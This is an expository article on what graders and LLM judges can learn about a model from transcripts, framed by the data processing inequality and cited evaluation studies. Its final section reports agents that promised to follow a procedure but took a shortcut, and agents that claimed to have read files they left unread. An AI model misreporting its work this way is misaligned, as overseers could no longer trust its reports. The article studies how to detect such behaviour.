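# What a grader can learn about an AI model from its transcripts alone

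## The data processing inequality applied to a grader

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it tends to behave. In a typical language model evaluation, the model answers questions or works through tasks, and the evaluator keeps a record of the text, called a transcript. A grader then reads the transcript and gives a verdict, such as a score, a label, or a pass or fail. The grader may be a person, a classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories) or a second language model.

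The evaluator often wants to know about a capability or disposition that no transcript shows directly, such as whether the model could find and exploit a serious software flaw, or whether it would behave differently if it believed that nobody was watching. D stands for this hidden property of the model, T for the transcript, and V for the verdict.

The data processing inequality is a theorem of information theory, the mathematical study of how much one thing reveals about another. It implies that if a grader has only the transcript to go on, its verdict cannot carry more information about D than the transcript does. The theorem seems almost obvious, and its proof takes two lines. Applying it is harder, because real graders often have information beyond the transcript, and the phrase "the information in a transcript" is ambiguous.

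### From property to verdict

A model under test is fixed and either has D or lacks it, so the probability that it has D describes the evaluator's uncertainty. Before the test, the evaluator can treat the model as a random draw from all the models that fit the facts known so far.

Suppose, as a running example, that half of the models in that collection have D. A telltale sign, such as a characteristic mistake or an unusually expert phrase, appears in 20% of the transcripts from models with D and in none from models without it. The two kinds of model otherwise write alike.

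The theorem applies to a chain D → T → V, in which the property (D) influences the transcript (T) and the transcript influences the verdict (V). Xie's lecture slides on information theory give the statistical version as parameter → sample → statistic. The chain assumes that the verdict is conditionally independent of D given the transcript, so P(V | T, D) = P(V | T). Randomness or lapses in the grader's judgment do not violate this assumption as long as they are unrelated to D. A grader that has heard a rumour about the model does violate it. A grader that is a copy of the model under test may also violate it, because the copy has the same property, which could affect how it reads the transcript.

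### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty. If D takes each value d with probability p(d), its entropy is H(D) = Σ p(d) log₂(1/p(d)), in bits. An even chance between two possibilities comes to exactly one bit, and certainty comes to zero. The conditional entropy H(D|T) is the uncertainty about D that remains after reading the transcript, averaged over the transcripts that might turn up. The difference is the mutual information:

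I(D;T) = H(D) − H(D|T).

In the example, H(D) is one bit. The sign appears in 10% of all transcripts, and when it appears, no uncertainty about D remains. In the other 90%, the probability of D falls from 1/2 to 4/9, which leaves 0.991 bits of uncertainty. So H(D|T) is 0.9 × 0.991, or 0.892 bits, and I(D;T) is 0.108 bits.

The figure of 0.108 bits is an average over transcripts. One transcript in ten settles the question, and the other nine barely change the grader's estimate. A grader who happens to get one of the decisive transcripts therefore learns far more than 0.108 bits, without violating the data processing inequality.

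### The inequality and its proof

Polyanskiy and Wu (2023), in *Information Theory*, a graduate textbook, prove the inequality from the chain rule for mutual information. The chain rule splits the information in a pair of things into the information in one of them plus whatever the other adds. There are two ways to split the pair of transcript and verdict:

I(D; T,V) = I(D;T) + I(D;V|T)

I(D; T,V) = I(D;V) + I(D;T|V).

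The term I(D;V|T) is what the verdict adds about D for somebody who has already read the transcript. Conditional independence makes it zero. Setting the two lines equal gives

I(D;V) = I(D;T) − I(D;T|V) ≤ I(D;T),

because mutual information is never negative.

The proof also gives the exact size of the loss, I(D;T|V), which is the information the transcript could still provide about D to somebody who has seen only the verdict. A grader that catches 90% of the telltale signs and raises a false alarm on 5% of the transcripts without one flags 22% of the transcripts from models with D (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05) and 5% of the rest. Its verdicts carry 0.048 bits about D, so 0.060 bits are lost. A telltale sign in the transcript makes it certain that the model has D, while a flag from this grader makes it only about 81% probable, and most of the transcript's information about D came from that certainty.

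Equality holds when I(D;T|V) is zero, that is, when the verdict keeps all the information about D in the transcript. Statisticians call such a verdict a sufficient statistic. It can be very short. For example, estimating a coin's bias from a hundred tosses requires only the number of heads, not their order. In the running example, a grader that reports "sign" or "no sign" without error discards nearly the whole transcript but loses no information about D.

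A judge can also lose information between reading a transcript and giving its verdict. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) looks for this loss in language models that compare or score answers. Such a judge computes many internal numbers, called activations, before it reaches a verdict. The chain is therefore transcript, activations, verdict, and the inequality applies at each link. Across 50 judges and eight benchmarks, the researchers recovered better information about which answer was preferable from the activations than from the judges' verdicts. This advantage vanished on two other benchmarks, where the judge scored one answer at a time against a rubric. The study's target was answer quality, which is easier to detect than a hidden property of a model, but information is lost in the same way.

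Information in this sense measures how much a grader's labels depend on the true labels, whether or not they match. A grader that always gives the wrong label therefore provides as many bits as one that always gives the right label. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025) describes a language-model judge that, working without the context of the texts it scored, gave problematic peer reviews much higher marks than good-faith ones (an effect size of −1.69). Anyone who knew to reverse such verdicts could use them, but finding that out requires evidence other than the verdicts.

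### Error rates

A parallel version of the inequality is stated in terms of error rates, which are less awkward than bits for someone deciding whether to release a model.

Let P be the distribution of transcripts from models with D, and Q the distribution from models without it. The total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between any event's probability under P and its probability under Q. In the example, the event with the largest difference is "the sign appears", which has probability 0.2 under P and 0 under Q, so TV is 0.2.

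A grader that answers "has D" on some set E of transcripts is right, at even odds, with probability ½P(E) + ½(1 − Q(E)). This equals ½ + ½(P(E) − Q(E)). The best grader chooses E so as to make P(E) − Q(E) as large as possible, and the largest possible value is TV by definition. Hence

best accuracy = (1 + TV)/2.

In the example, this is 60%. The perfect grader is right about every model without D and about one in five of the models with D.

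Processing cannot increase TV. Any set of verdicts corresponds to the set of transcripts that lead to them, so a difference between the verdicts must already exist between the transcripts. The same limit holds for a grader that uses randomness, because it averages over such sets. The imperfect grader multiplies TV by its hit rate minus its false-alarm rate, 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85. This lowers TV from 0.20 to 0.17 and accuracy from 60% to 58.5%. The grader loses more than half of the bits but only 1.5 percentage points of accuracy, which is a good reason to look at both measures.

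The error version also has the advantage of not requiring the evaluator's prior odds. Polyanskiy and Wu show that the smallest achievable sum of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate is 1 − TV, whatever share of models has the property. If only one model in a hundred had D, the mutual information in the example would fall to about 0.014 bits, mostly because there would be so little uncertainty to remove, but TV would still be 0.2. An evaluator who distrusts statements about "the probability that this model is dangerous" can use P and Q alone.

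More transcripts help, provided that P and Q differ at all. With ten independent transcripts, a model with D shows no sign of it in any of them with probability 0.8¹⁰, about 10.7%. TV rises to 0.893, and the perfect grader is right about 94.6% of the time. The imperfect grader benefits less. Suppose it judges each transcript separately, with independent errors, and reports only its flags. A model without D now has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, so it would be a mistake to treat a single flag as proof. The best rule is to conclude that the model has D only if there are at least two flags, and this rule is right 79.8% of the time.

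| What the evaluator sees | Information about D | TV | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One transcript | 0.108 bits | 0.20 | 60% |
| One verdict from the imperfect grader | 0.048 bits | 0.17 | 58.5% |
| Ten transcripts | 0.746 bits | 0.893 | 94.6% |
| Ten verdicts from the imperfect grader | 0.38 bits | 0.595 | 79.8% |

Ten transcripts carry less than ten times the 0.108 bits that one carries, because there is only one bit to learn and a second sign adds no information once the grader has seen the first.

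An extra observation doesn't always improve accuracy. Suppose each transcript gives a clue that points the right way 60% of the time, for both kinds of model. Two clues either agree or cancel out, so an evaluator with two is right exactly 60% of the time, the same as with one. Polyanskiy and Wu describe this as total variation "getting stuck". The second clue still adds mutual information, which becomes useful when a third clue breaks the tie and raises accuracy to 64.8%. All of this assumes that the transcripts are independent, and ten near-identical answers to one question are closer to one transcript than to ten.

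### Displayed, encoded, readable

People who agree on all the mathematics above can still disagree about whether a grader can find an ability that the transcript does not encode, because "encode" has more than one sense.

A transcript displays a property if it states the property or shows it openly, as a correct solution to a hard problem shows the ability to solve it. A transcript encodes a property if the two are statistically dependent, so that I(D;T) is above zero. A property is readable to a particular grader if that grader can recover it from the text. Whether a grader can infer a property that the transcript doesn't encode depends on what "encode" means. If it means display, the grader may well be able to, because it can infer an undisplayed ability from traits that go with it. The data processing inequality concerns only statistical dependence, and in that sense of "encode" the grader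 can't infer the property without help from outside the transcript.

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) provides good experimental evidence that transcripts encode abilities they don't display. The paper studies what to do with a benchmark, a standard set of test problems, once the best models all score close to full marks. The experimenters split the problems in several benchmarks into easy ones, which the three strongest older models had all solved, and hard ones. They then showed graders complete transcripts of newer models' correct solutions to the easy problems, including the models' written reasoning and tool calls. The graders had to predict each newer model's ability on the hard problems using only these transcripts and the transcripts and known abilities of older reference models.

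Every transcript earned full marks, so marks could not distinguish the models. Across 16 models and four subject areas, a baseline that gave every new model the average ability of the older ones had a mean squared error of 1.37. A language-model judge that compared transcripts two at a time reduced the error to 0.26. No transcript included a solution to a hard problem, but the way a model solved easy problems revealed much about how it would do on hard ones.

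The same experiment shows that how much a grader learns from transcripts depends on its method. Given the same transcripts, a predictor built on surface features such as length and prose style had an error of 0.86. Scoring each transcript by itself gave an error of 1.01, as did a method based on text embeddings, which represent a text's content as a list of numbers. None of these three methods placed significantly more probability on the true abilities than the baseline did. If the experimenters had tried only these methods, they might have concluded that the transcripts contained little information about those abilities.

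It also matters which parts of the record T includes. Without the models' reasoning, the pairwise judge's error rose from 0.18 to 0.62 on coding and from 0.27 to 0.94 on science. Without tool interactions, it rose from 0.20 to 0.79 on cybersecurity and did not change on coding. Each deletion produces a smaller transcript with its own limit, so stating a bound requires specifying what the transcript contains.

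Inference from associated traits can fail when the association changes. The study's judges were first asked to assess reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, in the group from early 2025. Judges calibrated on the previous half-year's models underestimated the mathematical ability of all five reasoning models they assessed, with a mean squared error of 6.20, against 0.24 for three ordinary models from the same period. The new transcripts may have encoded ability perfectly well, but the judges had learned associations that did not hold for them.

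### What the bound takes for granted

The inequality's meaning for an actual grader depends on three conditions: the grader has no outside knowledge, does not choose the questions, and has unlimited computing power.

Outside knowledge, K, is anything the grader uses that is not in the transcript, such as an answer key or a fact about how the developer trained the model. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) gives the example of a fluent, careful answer that declines to guess. The reader can see its error only by comparing the answer with a source passage. The method in *Graders Should Cheat* (Zhou, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) is to give graders privileged information of this kind.

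None of this refutes the theorem. A grader with outside knowledge works from the pair (T,K), so the chain runs D → (T,K) → V and the same proof gives the general bound:

I(D;V) ≤ I(D;T,K).

The right-hand side equals I(D;T) + I(D;K|T) by the chain rule. The second term is the grader's extra allowance, the information K adds about D once the grader has read the transcript. It can be large even when K alone gives no information about D. Polyanskiy and Wu give the standard example. Let D and K be two independent fair coin tosses, and let T record only whether they match. Neither T nor K alone gives any information about D, but together they determine it, which amounts to one bit of information.

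A grader's general knowledge, such as of English or programming, is part of the processing rather than K, because it is the same whichever kind of model produced the transcript. The theorem assumes an ideal grader that already knows how often each kind of model produces each transcript. Real graders have to learn these frequencies, which is why the older reference models were so useful in the saturation experiment.

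The bound can also help detect when a grader has used information from outside the transcript. In the running example, the ceiling is 60%, so a grader that was right 70% of the time over many models, with one transcript for each, would suggest that it had another source of information. *Reverse Data-Processing Theorems and Computational Second Laws* (Buscemi, 2016) calls a process without such a source "computationally isolated" and proves a converse. If no processing of one signal could reproduce the behaviour of another, then there is some hidden message that a reader can guess correctly more often from the second signal than from the first. The converse holds for the probability of a correct guess but fails for mutual information. It also does not guarantee that an outside source will improve guesses about the particular property an evaluator tests.

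A grader that follows up a suspicious answer with a sharper question changes the transcript, so the bound for the old transcript no longer applies. The bound for the new one does, with T now standing for the whole exchange, including the questions. If a better question brought out the telltale sign in 60% of transcripts, TV would be 0.6 and the ceiling 80%. The ceiling would rise because the grader had obtained better transcripts, not because it had learned more from the old ones. At the other extreme, *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that models with different dispositions can behave identically throughout a given evaluation. TV is then zero, and at even odds every grader of that evaluation is right half of the time.

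The inequality holds for every grader, but one with limited computing power may be unable to reach the ceiling. If the telltale sign appeared only in encrypted form, under a cipher that would take centuries to break, the transcript would still carry 0.108 bits about D, but no practical grader could extract any of that information. Supplying a decrypted copy would increase what the grader can learn without increasing I(D;T). Buscemi makes the same point about communication, where decoding is usually necessary to make a signal readable but adds no information to it.

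Processing can therefore help a limited reader, and several theorists have defined information to reflect this. Finzi, Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, explain how computation can create information for an observer with bounded resources. A related measure, usable information, depends on the reader as well as the text, and it can rise under processing while I(D;T) stays the same. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) describes usable information as violating the classical data processing inequality, which is a little strong because usable information is a different quantity from Shannon's.

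## A grader with an answer key

An answer key can help a grader judge a model's ability even if the key contains no information about the model. Suppose an evaluator asks a model whether the price of a particular share rose on a given day in 1987. The transcript contains only the question and a one-word answer, with no reasoning or tool calls. The model is equally likely to be strong, answering such questions correctly 90% of the time, or weak, answering them correctly 50% of the time. The grader has no record of share prices, so it considers "yes" and "no" equally likely to be the correct answer.

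A strong model says "yes" with probability ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.1 = ½, and so does a weak one. The answer alone therefore carries no information about which model wrote it, and I(D;T) = 0. The key, K, is the true answer. The share price had nothing to do with which model the evaluator is now testing, so I(D;K) = 0 as well. But the general bound for a grader with outside knowledge is I(D;T,K), and by the chain rule

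I(D;T,K) = I(D;K) + I(D;T|K) = 0 + I(D;T|K).

The remaining term is positive because a grader with the key can see whether the answer is right. Let h(p) be the entropy of an event with probability p. Averaged over the two kinds of model, an answer is right 70% of the time, so before grading, the uncertainty about whether it is right is h(0.7) = 0.881 bits. Knowing which model is answering reduces the average uncertainty to ½h(0.9) + ½h(0.5) = 0.734 bits. The difference, 0.147 bits, is how much the answer and the key together reveal about the model. A right answer raises the probability that the model is strong from 50% to 64%, and a wrong one lowers it to 17%.

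| What the grader has | Information about D | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, no key | 0 bits | 50% |
| One answer and the key | 0.147 bits | 70% |
| One answer and a key that is right 90% of the time | 0.085 bits | 66% |
| Answers to ten different questions, no key | 0 bits | 50% |
| Answers to ten different questions and the key | 0.761 bits | 93.8% |

More questions don't help a grader without a key, because both models' answers look like coin flips to it. Asking the same question twice can help. If a model's mistakes are independent between attempts, a strong model agrees with itself 82% of the time and a weak one 50%, which gives the grader 0.085 bits of information about which model answered. But a model that made the same mistake every time would also pass this test.

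The third row of the table uses the same arithmetic. Another strong model's answer can serve as a key that is right 90% of the time, as long as the two models' mistakes are independent. An answer from a model that is only guessing is useless as a key.

### What keys do for real graders

Zhou and colleagues gave language-model graders information that the tested models did not receive, such as reference answers, guidelines on what to reward, and descriptions of images. The graders were general-purpose models from 2024 with no extra training, and they compared pairs of answers to the same prompt.

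| Benchmark and measure | Grader | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, accuracy | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 88.1% | 94.4% |
| RewardBench, accuracy | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 82.1% | 88.0% |
| Vibe-Eval, correlation with human ratings | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.275 | 0.638 |
| Vibe-Eval, correlation with human ratings | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.280 | 0.578 |
| MathOdyssey, correlation with expert ratings | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.34 | 0.71 |

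RewardBench has 2,985 pairs of answers, and the grader has to pick the one people preferred in each pair. On this benchmark, the graders got only guidelines. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the guidelines for the chat and safety questions from small samples of rated answers, and the experimenters wrote one by hand for the rest. The guidelines helped most on the hard chat questions, where the weaker grader's accuracy rose from 63.5% to 77.2%. Since some of the guidelines came from rated answers, part of the gain may come from learning what this benchmark's raters liked.

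On Vibe-Eval's 269 questions about images, the reference answer helped the grader, Gemini 1.5 Pro, most. By itself it raised the grader's correlation with human ratings to 0.571, while guidelines alone raised it to 0.317 and an image description alone to 0.346. With all three, the grader agreed with the average human rating better than a single human rater did (0.55). However, the human raters had also seen the reference answers, which probably made it easier for the grader to agree with them.

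The MathOdyssey problems are at mathematics Olympiad level. A simple program that checked only the final answer reached a correlation of 0.60 with the experts, which is most of what the best grader achieved with the full solution.

Zhou and colleagues also turned the solutions into hints for the models under test. Without hints, two Gemini models scored nearly the same on problems they almost never solved. With one or two hints, their scores differed clearly, and with three, both models solved most of the problems. The hints improved the transcripts themselves, as a sharper question would.

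How much an answer key helps a grader depends on the key's quality. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) found that language-model judges do badly on questions they could not answer themselves, even when their overall agreement with people looks high. A small judge with good references agreed with human annotators better than a much stronger judge with model-written references. Judges without a reference tend to give credit for wrong answers, according to Chalamalasetti and Vajjala, as cited in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026). The same paper notes that judges relying only on a reference mark down correct answers that the reference omits.

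The grader also has to follow the key. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the correct reference answers in four question sets with wrong ones and asked 13 judges to grade strictly by the reference. With randomly chosen wrong references on science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy at this grading fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. The judges often rejected answers that matched the reference because they believed a different answer was correct. When the wrong reference matched the judge's own belief, the problem nearly disappeared.

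A judge that overrides a false key may help its user, but it may also override a true key when its own answer is wrong, which is when the key is most useful. Bigger models were not reliably better at following the key, but one model's reasoning version lost far less accuracy than its ordinary version, and GPT-5 never lost more than three percentage points. The problem may therefore be much smaller for current judges than it was for GPT-4o.

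### Using a model's judgments in place of true labels

Answer keys are expensive because experts usually have to write them. An evaluator may therefore hope to pay for a few true labels and have a model judge the rest. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) worked out how much this can save.

In this setting, every answer has a true score of 1 or 0, and a judge supplies a second score, also 1 or 0, that is easier to obtain. The evaluator wants to estimate the model's average true score, b. Averaging the judge's scores would reproduce the judge's bias, no matter how many scores there were. The evaluator can instead measure the bias on a random sample of answers that have both scores, and subtract it from the average of the judge's scores. The estimate is then right on average, which leaves the question of how precise it is.

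Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can gain more from a judge's scores than it would from multiplying the number of true labels by 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the true ones. They assume that the judge agrees with the true scores at least half the time, but no more often than the tested model is right. Under this assumption ρ² is at most ½, so even unlimited judgments help no more than doubling the number of true labels would.

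An example shows where the factor of two comes from. Suppose the model gets 90 answers out of 100 correct, and the judge also makes 10 mistakes per 100. In the best case for the evaluator, the judge fails all 10 wrong answers and mistakenly fails 10 correct ones. The 80 answers it passes are all correct, so no uncertainty remains about them. Half of the 20 it fails are correct, so each of those has a variance of ¼. The average remaining variance is 0.2 × ¼ = 0.05, compared with 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 without the judge. The ratio is 1.8, so 100 true labels with unlimited judgments give the same precision as 180 true labels alone.

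A good model rarely fails, so a judge that errs as often as the model does can raise as many false alarms as there are real failures. The proof implies a limit of 2b for a model with accuracy b, which approaches 2 as accuracy approaches 100%.

A more accurate judge raises the limit. If the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, with ε below 1, the limit becomes 2/ε, so a judge that makes half as many mistakes could multiply the labels by at most four. The actual gain may be well below the limit. If the judge in the example marked only 5 right answers as wrong and made no other mistakes, the factor would be 2.7.

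In experiments on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the factor stayed below two, often far below, except when the best models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 stood in for expert raters of chatbot answers, it never reached two.

An evaluator who uses a judge's answers in place of the true labels can rank models in the wrong order, even if the judge is usually right. Suppose the judge is right on 80 of 100 yes/no questions. Model A is right on the same 80 and 5 more, and model B is right on the same 80 and 10 more. Model A agrees with the judge on 95 questions and model B on only 90, so the better model gets the lower score. Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal always happens when every tested model is right wherever the judge is right. If an evaluator knows only that a judge agrees with the true labels 90% of the time, they can safely rank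 only models whose true scores differ by more than 20 percentage points.

These results assume that the labels cover a random sample of answers and that the estimate must be right on average whatever the judge's error rates are. An evaluator who already knows something about those error rates has more information to use, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds such rates into the estimate. The factor of two also doesn't apply when checking an answer is much easier than producing it.

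An answer key often makes checking easier, so the gains that Zhou and colleagues found are consistent with this theorem. A judge with a good reference can be more accurate than the model it grades. But someone must first supply a reference for every question, so the method saves work only when the same references are reused to grade later models.

Adding more judges is a poor substitute for an answer key if they make the same mistakes, because a majority vote can't correct an error that most of them share. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three language-model judges graded the items that another judge had got wrong on HealthBench, a medical benchmark. They gave the same wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, about twice the 27.5% expected if their errors had been independent.

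### Influences that carry no information

Something from outside the transcript can change a verdict without making it more informative. Let L be a label that an experimenter attaches to an answer at random, such as "written by an expert". L is independent of both the model and the text, so I(D;T,L) = I(D;T) and the label does not raise the ceiling. If the grader follows the label, it adds noise to its verdicts. In the share-price example, a grader with the key is right 70% of the time. If it based 30% of its verdicts on a random label instead, its accuracy would fall to 64%.

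In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) measured how often judges follow such labels. They took 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories, and gave each text a made-up label stating its origin. Six models, most of them from 2024 and early 2025, chose the better text in each pair and gave a reason. The researchers then swapped the labels and asked again.

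When GPT-4o compared two stories, it chose the first 16 percentage points more often when that story was labelled as written by a human and the second as written by a language model than when the labels were swapped. For Gemma 3 27B the difference was 45 points. GPT-4o never mentioned the label when explaining its choices, and Gemma mentioned it 1.5% of the time. Labelling stories with dates shifted Claude 3 Haiku's choices by 71 points towards those labelled as written in 2025 over those labelled 1950, and it never mentioned the date. Some other effects were only a few points, which could easily be chance with 100 pairs.

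The judges' explanations were also unreliable when a label had little effect. On factual questions, Qwen3-235B mentioned the writers' supposed ethnicity in 46% of its explanations, although swapping the ethnicity labels hardly changed its choices. An evaluator who wants to know whether a label matters should therefore swap the labels and compare the verdicts, since the judge's stated reasons could mislead whether or not the label matters.

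A label informs a grader only if it is true and relevant to what the grader is trying to find out. Otherwise it can only bias the verdict. If an answer about medicine is correctly dated 1950, the date is some reason to doubt it. A true note that a leading laboratory built the model is evidence about the model's ability, so it belongs in K. But a verdict based on that note partly repeats what the evaluator knew before the test, and the evaluator would be wrong to count it as new evidence from the transcript.

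A judge's relationship to a model can also affect its verdicts. Developers often train a new model on text written by an older one, and Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, tested whether the older model, acting as a judge, favours the newer one. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained separate copies of two small models on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the trained copies against one another.

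The researchers measured favouritism by how far a student's win rate under its own teacher exceeded its average win rate under the two teachers. For students of GPT-4o and Gemini built on Mistral 7B, the excess was 23.6%. It fell to 8.9% when the judges were models closely related to the teachers, and to 2.8% when they were more distantly related. But it was close to zero when students of GPT-4o were compared with students of Llama 3.3.

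When asked to pick out their own students' answers, the judges did about as well as chance. Yet BERT, a much smaller language model that the researchers trained to identify which of three students had written an answer, was right 82.4% of the time, so the text did contain information about each student's teacher. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the favouritism between the GPT-4o and Gemini students fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

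Unlike an invented label, this influence reaches the judge through the transcript, so it is consistent with the data processing inequality. The verdict carries information about who trained the model, which the judge may mistake for information about the model's quality. Favouritism was weakest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics problems, presumably because judging them depends less on taste.

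Detecting favouritism also requires something like an answer key. If a judge gives its own answers higher marks, those answers may simply be better. Chen, Wang and colleagues, in *Beyond the Surface*, therefore use trusted "gold" judgments to separate real quality from self-preference. In the study of students and teachers, warning the judge about the bias did not help, but adjusting its scores using a separate set of examples reduced a measure of biased errors from 17.8 to 7.3.

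Giving the grader a key for each question may not be enough to remove its biases. With privileged information, the share of errors by Zhou and colleagues' grader that a preference for longer answers could explain fell from 73.3% to 63.6%, but the share that self-preference could explain rose from 43.3% to 45.5%. The total number of errors probably fell, so the number that self-preference could explain may still have fallen too.

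### When the grader can work out the answer

Suppose that, instead of the share-price question, the evaluator asks whether the trillionth binary digit of π is a 1. A strong model is again right 90% of the time and a weak one 50%. As before, a grader that can't do the calculation learns nothing from the answer alone and 0.147 bits from the answer with the key.

For the theorem, though, the two questions are quite different. The digit follows from the question, and the question is part of the transcript. An ideal grader with unlimited computing power can work out the key for itself, so K adds nothing once T is known:

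I(D;K|T) = 0, and therefore I(D;T,K) = I(D;T) = 0.147 bits.

Like the decrypted copy of an encrypted transcript, the key saves the grader a long computation but supplies no Shannon information.

The same is true of the Olympiad solutions that doubled Claude 3.5 Sonnet's correlation with the experts. Each problem determined its answer, but the grader could not work it out reliably. A description of an image that the grader can already see is a similar shortcut. Guidelines distilled from people's ratings are different, because they can reveal preferences that the grader could not work out by thinking about the question.

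A grader that can reliably find the right answer therefore doesn't need a key for such problems, though a key may still reduce the computation grading takes. If the grader's own solutions are only as reliable as the model's, it is like Dorner and colleagues' fallible judge, and a correct key helps it a great deal. A grader that can recall the share price from its training already has the key, but otherwise it can't work out the price by reasoning, however much computing power it has.

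## Judging what an agent did from what it says it did

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools, for example by opening files or issuing refunds. Its work produces both the text it writes to the user, including its account of what it did, and a tool-call log, in which the surrounding software records each tool the agent used, its inputs and the results. An evaluator who gives a grader only the text leaves out evidence they already had in the log.

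*The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) uses the data processing inequality to argue that no reader, human or machine, can reliably tell from the text alone whether an agent followed an instructed procedure. Here D is a fact about a single session, not a lasting trait of the model.

### Fifty files and a shortcut

In Shin's main task, an agent has to open and check 50 files one at a time, but it also has a tool that reads them all at once. The compliance score is the share of files that the agent opened individually, according to the log. Shin tested GPT-4o, the smaller GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4, Mistral Small 24B, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all at least a generation behind the models of late 2026. Each model had ten sessions with the default prompt, and the score was 0% in all 60. In at least 90% of these sessions, the agent claimed in its text to follow the procedure. Claude Sonnet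 4 agreed to the procedure in all ten of its sessions.

The result depends heavily on the prompt. Shin summarises the default prompt only as "check these files", so some agents may not have realised how much the method mattered. When the prompt explicitly banned batch reading, four of the six models scored between 90% and 100%, but Llama reached 10% and GPT-4o stayed at 0%. A single corrective message fixed all 30 default-prompt sessions in which Shin tried it.

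Shin then asked ten volunteers without special expertise to sort 29 items from these experiments into genuine, partial and false compliance. They were meant to see only the agents' text, not the tool calls, but one knew about the tool calls, so the main result covers the other nine. Their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.130, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The agent had complied in 15 of the items, and the majority of raters identified none of them.

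Six language models also judged the items from the text. They were right 40–53% of the time on average and 60% at best, compared with about 33% for random guessing among three labels. Shin calls these figures preliminary. Scoring from the logs was at least 95% accurate, but that was with the three labels merged into two, and the true labels themselves came from the logs.

### What the theorem leaves open

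Under the data processing inequality, readers can't get more information about what an agent did than its text contains. That amount could be anywhere from none to enough to settle the question, and only evidence about how agents write can show how much it is.

Shin's theorem seems stronger because it concerns a different quantity, the part of the agent's behaviour that the text does not predict. Let B be 1 if the agent followed the procedure and 0 if it did not, and let E[B|T] be the best prediction of B from the text T. The theorem concerns the residual, B − E[B|T]. It leaves out E[B|T], which contains everything a reader could learn about B from the text.

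The proof also assumes that the residual is independent of the text. For a yes-or-no outcome, this comes close to assuming the conclusion. Suppose compliance is 90% likely given one text and 50% likely given another. The residual is either 0.1 or −0.9 after the first text, and either 0.5 or −0.5 after the second, so it depends on the text. It can be independent only if compliance is equally likely given every text, which is what Shin wants to prove, or if every text makes the outcome certain, which contradicts that conclusion. With a graded score, such as the share of files opened individually, the assumption can hold even when the text predicts most of the variation.

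In the experiment with raters, kappa measures how much the raters agree with one another, not how much the transcripts reveal. Suppose half the sessions were compliant, and one rater in nine could identify them perfectly while the other eight judged by coin toss. Every pair of raters would agree about as often as chance predicts, so kappa would be close to zero even though the text contained enough information to classify every session correctly.

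The score of 0 out of 15 is also hard to interpret by itself, because a panel that never answered "compliant" would get it whatever the text contained. To find out whether the raters had learned anything from the text, one would have to compare how often they answered "compliant" for the 15 compliant items and for the other 14.

The model judges did better than random guessing, which suggests that the text holds some information, but the evidence is weak. The best judge scored 60%, only two or three items better than a judge that answered "compliant" every time, which would have been right on 15 of 29 items, or 52%.

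Shin's other experiments give a better reason to think text can be informative. Average compliance was 0% for reading files, 4% for masking personal data before analysing it, 20% for comparing sources, 63% for reporting after each file and 97% for recording the reasons for decisions. A reader can usually tell from the text which task the agent was doing. If the averages were shares of sessions and the five tasks were equally common, someone who knew the rates could guess whether the agent complied from the task alone and be right 87% of the time, compared with 63% for always guessing "not compliant". Shin matched the sessions in the blinded test, which may have removed this clue.

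Shin can conclude that these six models often promised to follow a procedure and then took a shortcut, and that nine non-experts could not tell when this had happened. No reader can distinguish two sessions that produce the same text, but we can only learn how often compliant and non-compliant sessions do so by measuring it.

### How much an agent's report reveals

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) uses a scripted agent that handles refund requests at a simulated support desk. A program inserts one fault into a correct run, such as issuing a refund without checking eligibility. For four of the six kinds of fault, the agent's final reply is identical to the one in the correct run, so a judge that sees only the request and the reply cannot tell the two runs apart.

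Qwen 2.5 14B, a small open model, still flagged between 34% and 76% of these faulty runs, depending on the kind of fault. But the judge flagged the matching correct runs just as often, so its hit rate minus its false-alarm rate was zero and it showed no ability to tell the two apart.

Real agents don't reuse a script's wording, and their replies can reveal their faults. Mohammadi also had the Qwen model run the support desk itself for 60 episodes, and an automatic check found faults in 13. A judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged 11 of those 13 and 18 of the other 47, so the replies carried some information. A judge that saw every step flagged 6 of the 13 and 4 of the 47. These numbers are small, and the automatic check can't detect two of the six kinds of fault.

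Newer models also misreport their work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including Claude Fable 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, by asking them to review collections of files and comparing their reports with their tool calls. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent claimed to have read everything, in 27.5% it did not mention the gap, and in 19.6% it admitted the gap. The researchers designed the tasks to be demanding, so the rates for ordinary work may be lower.

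If agents that read every file never say they skipped some, an admission of skipping files proves that the review was incomplete. On average, knowing whether an agent made such an admission provides 0.08 bits of information about completeness, out of a possible 0.91. But a reader's best guess is "incomplete" either way, because 63% of the runs without an admission were also incomplete.

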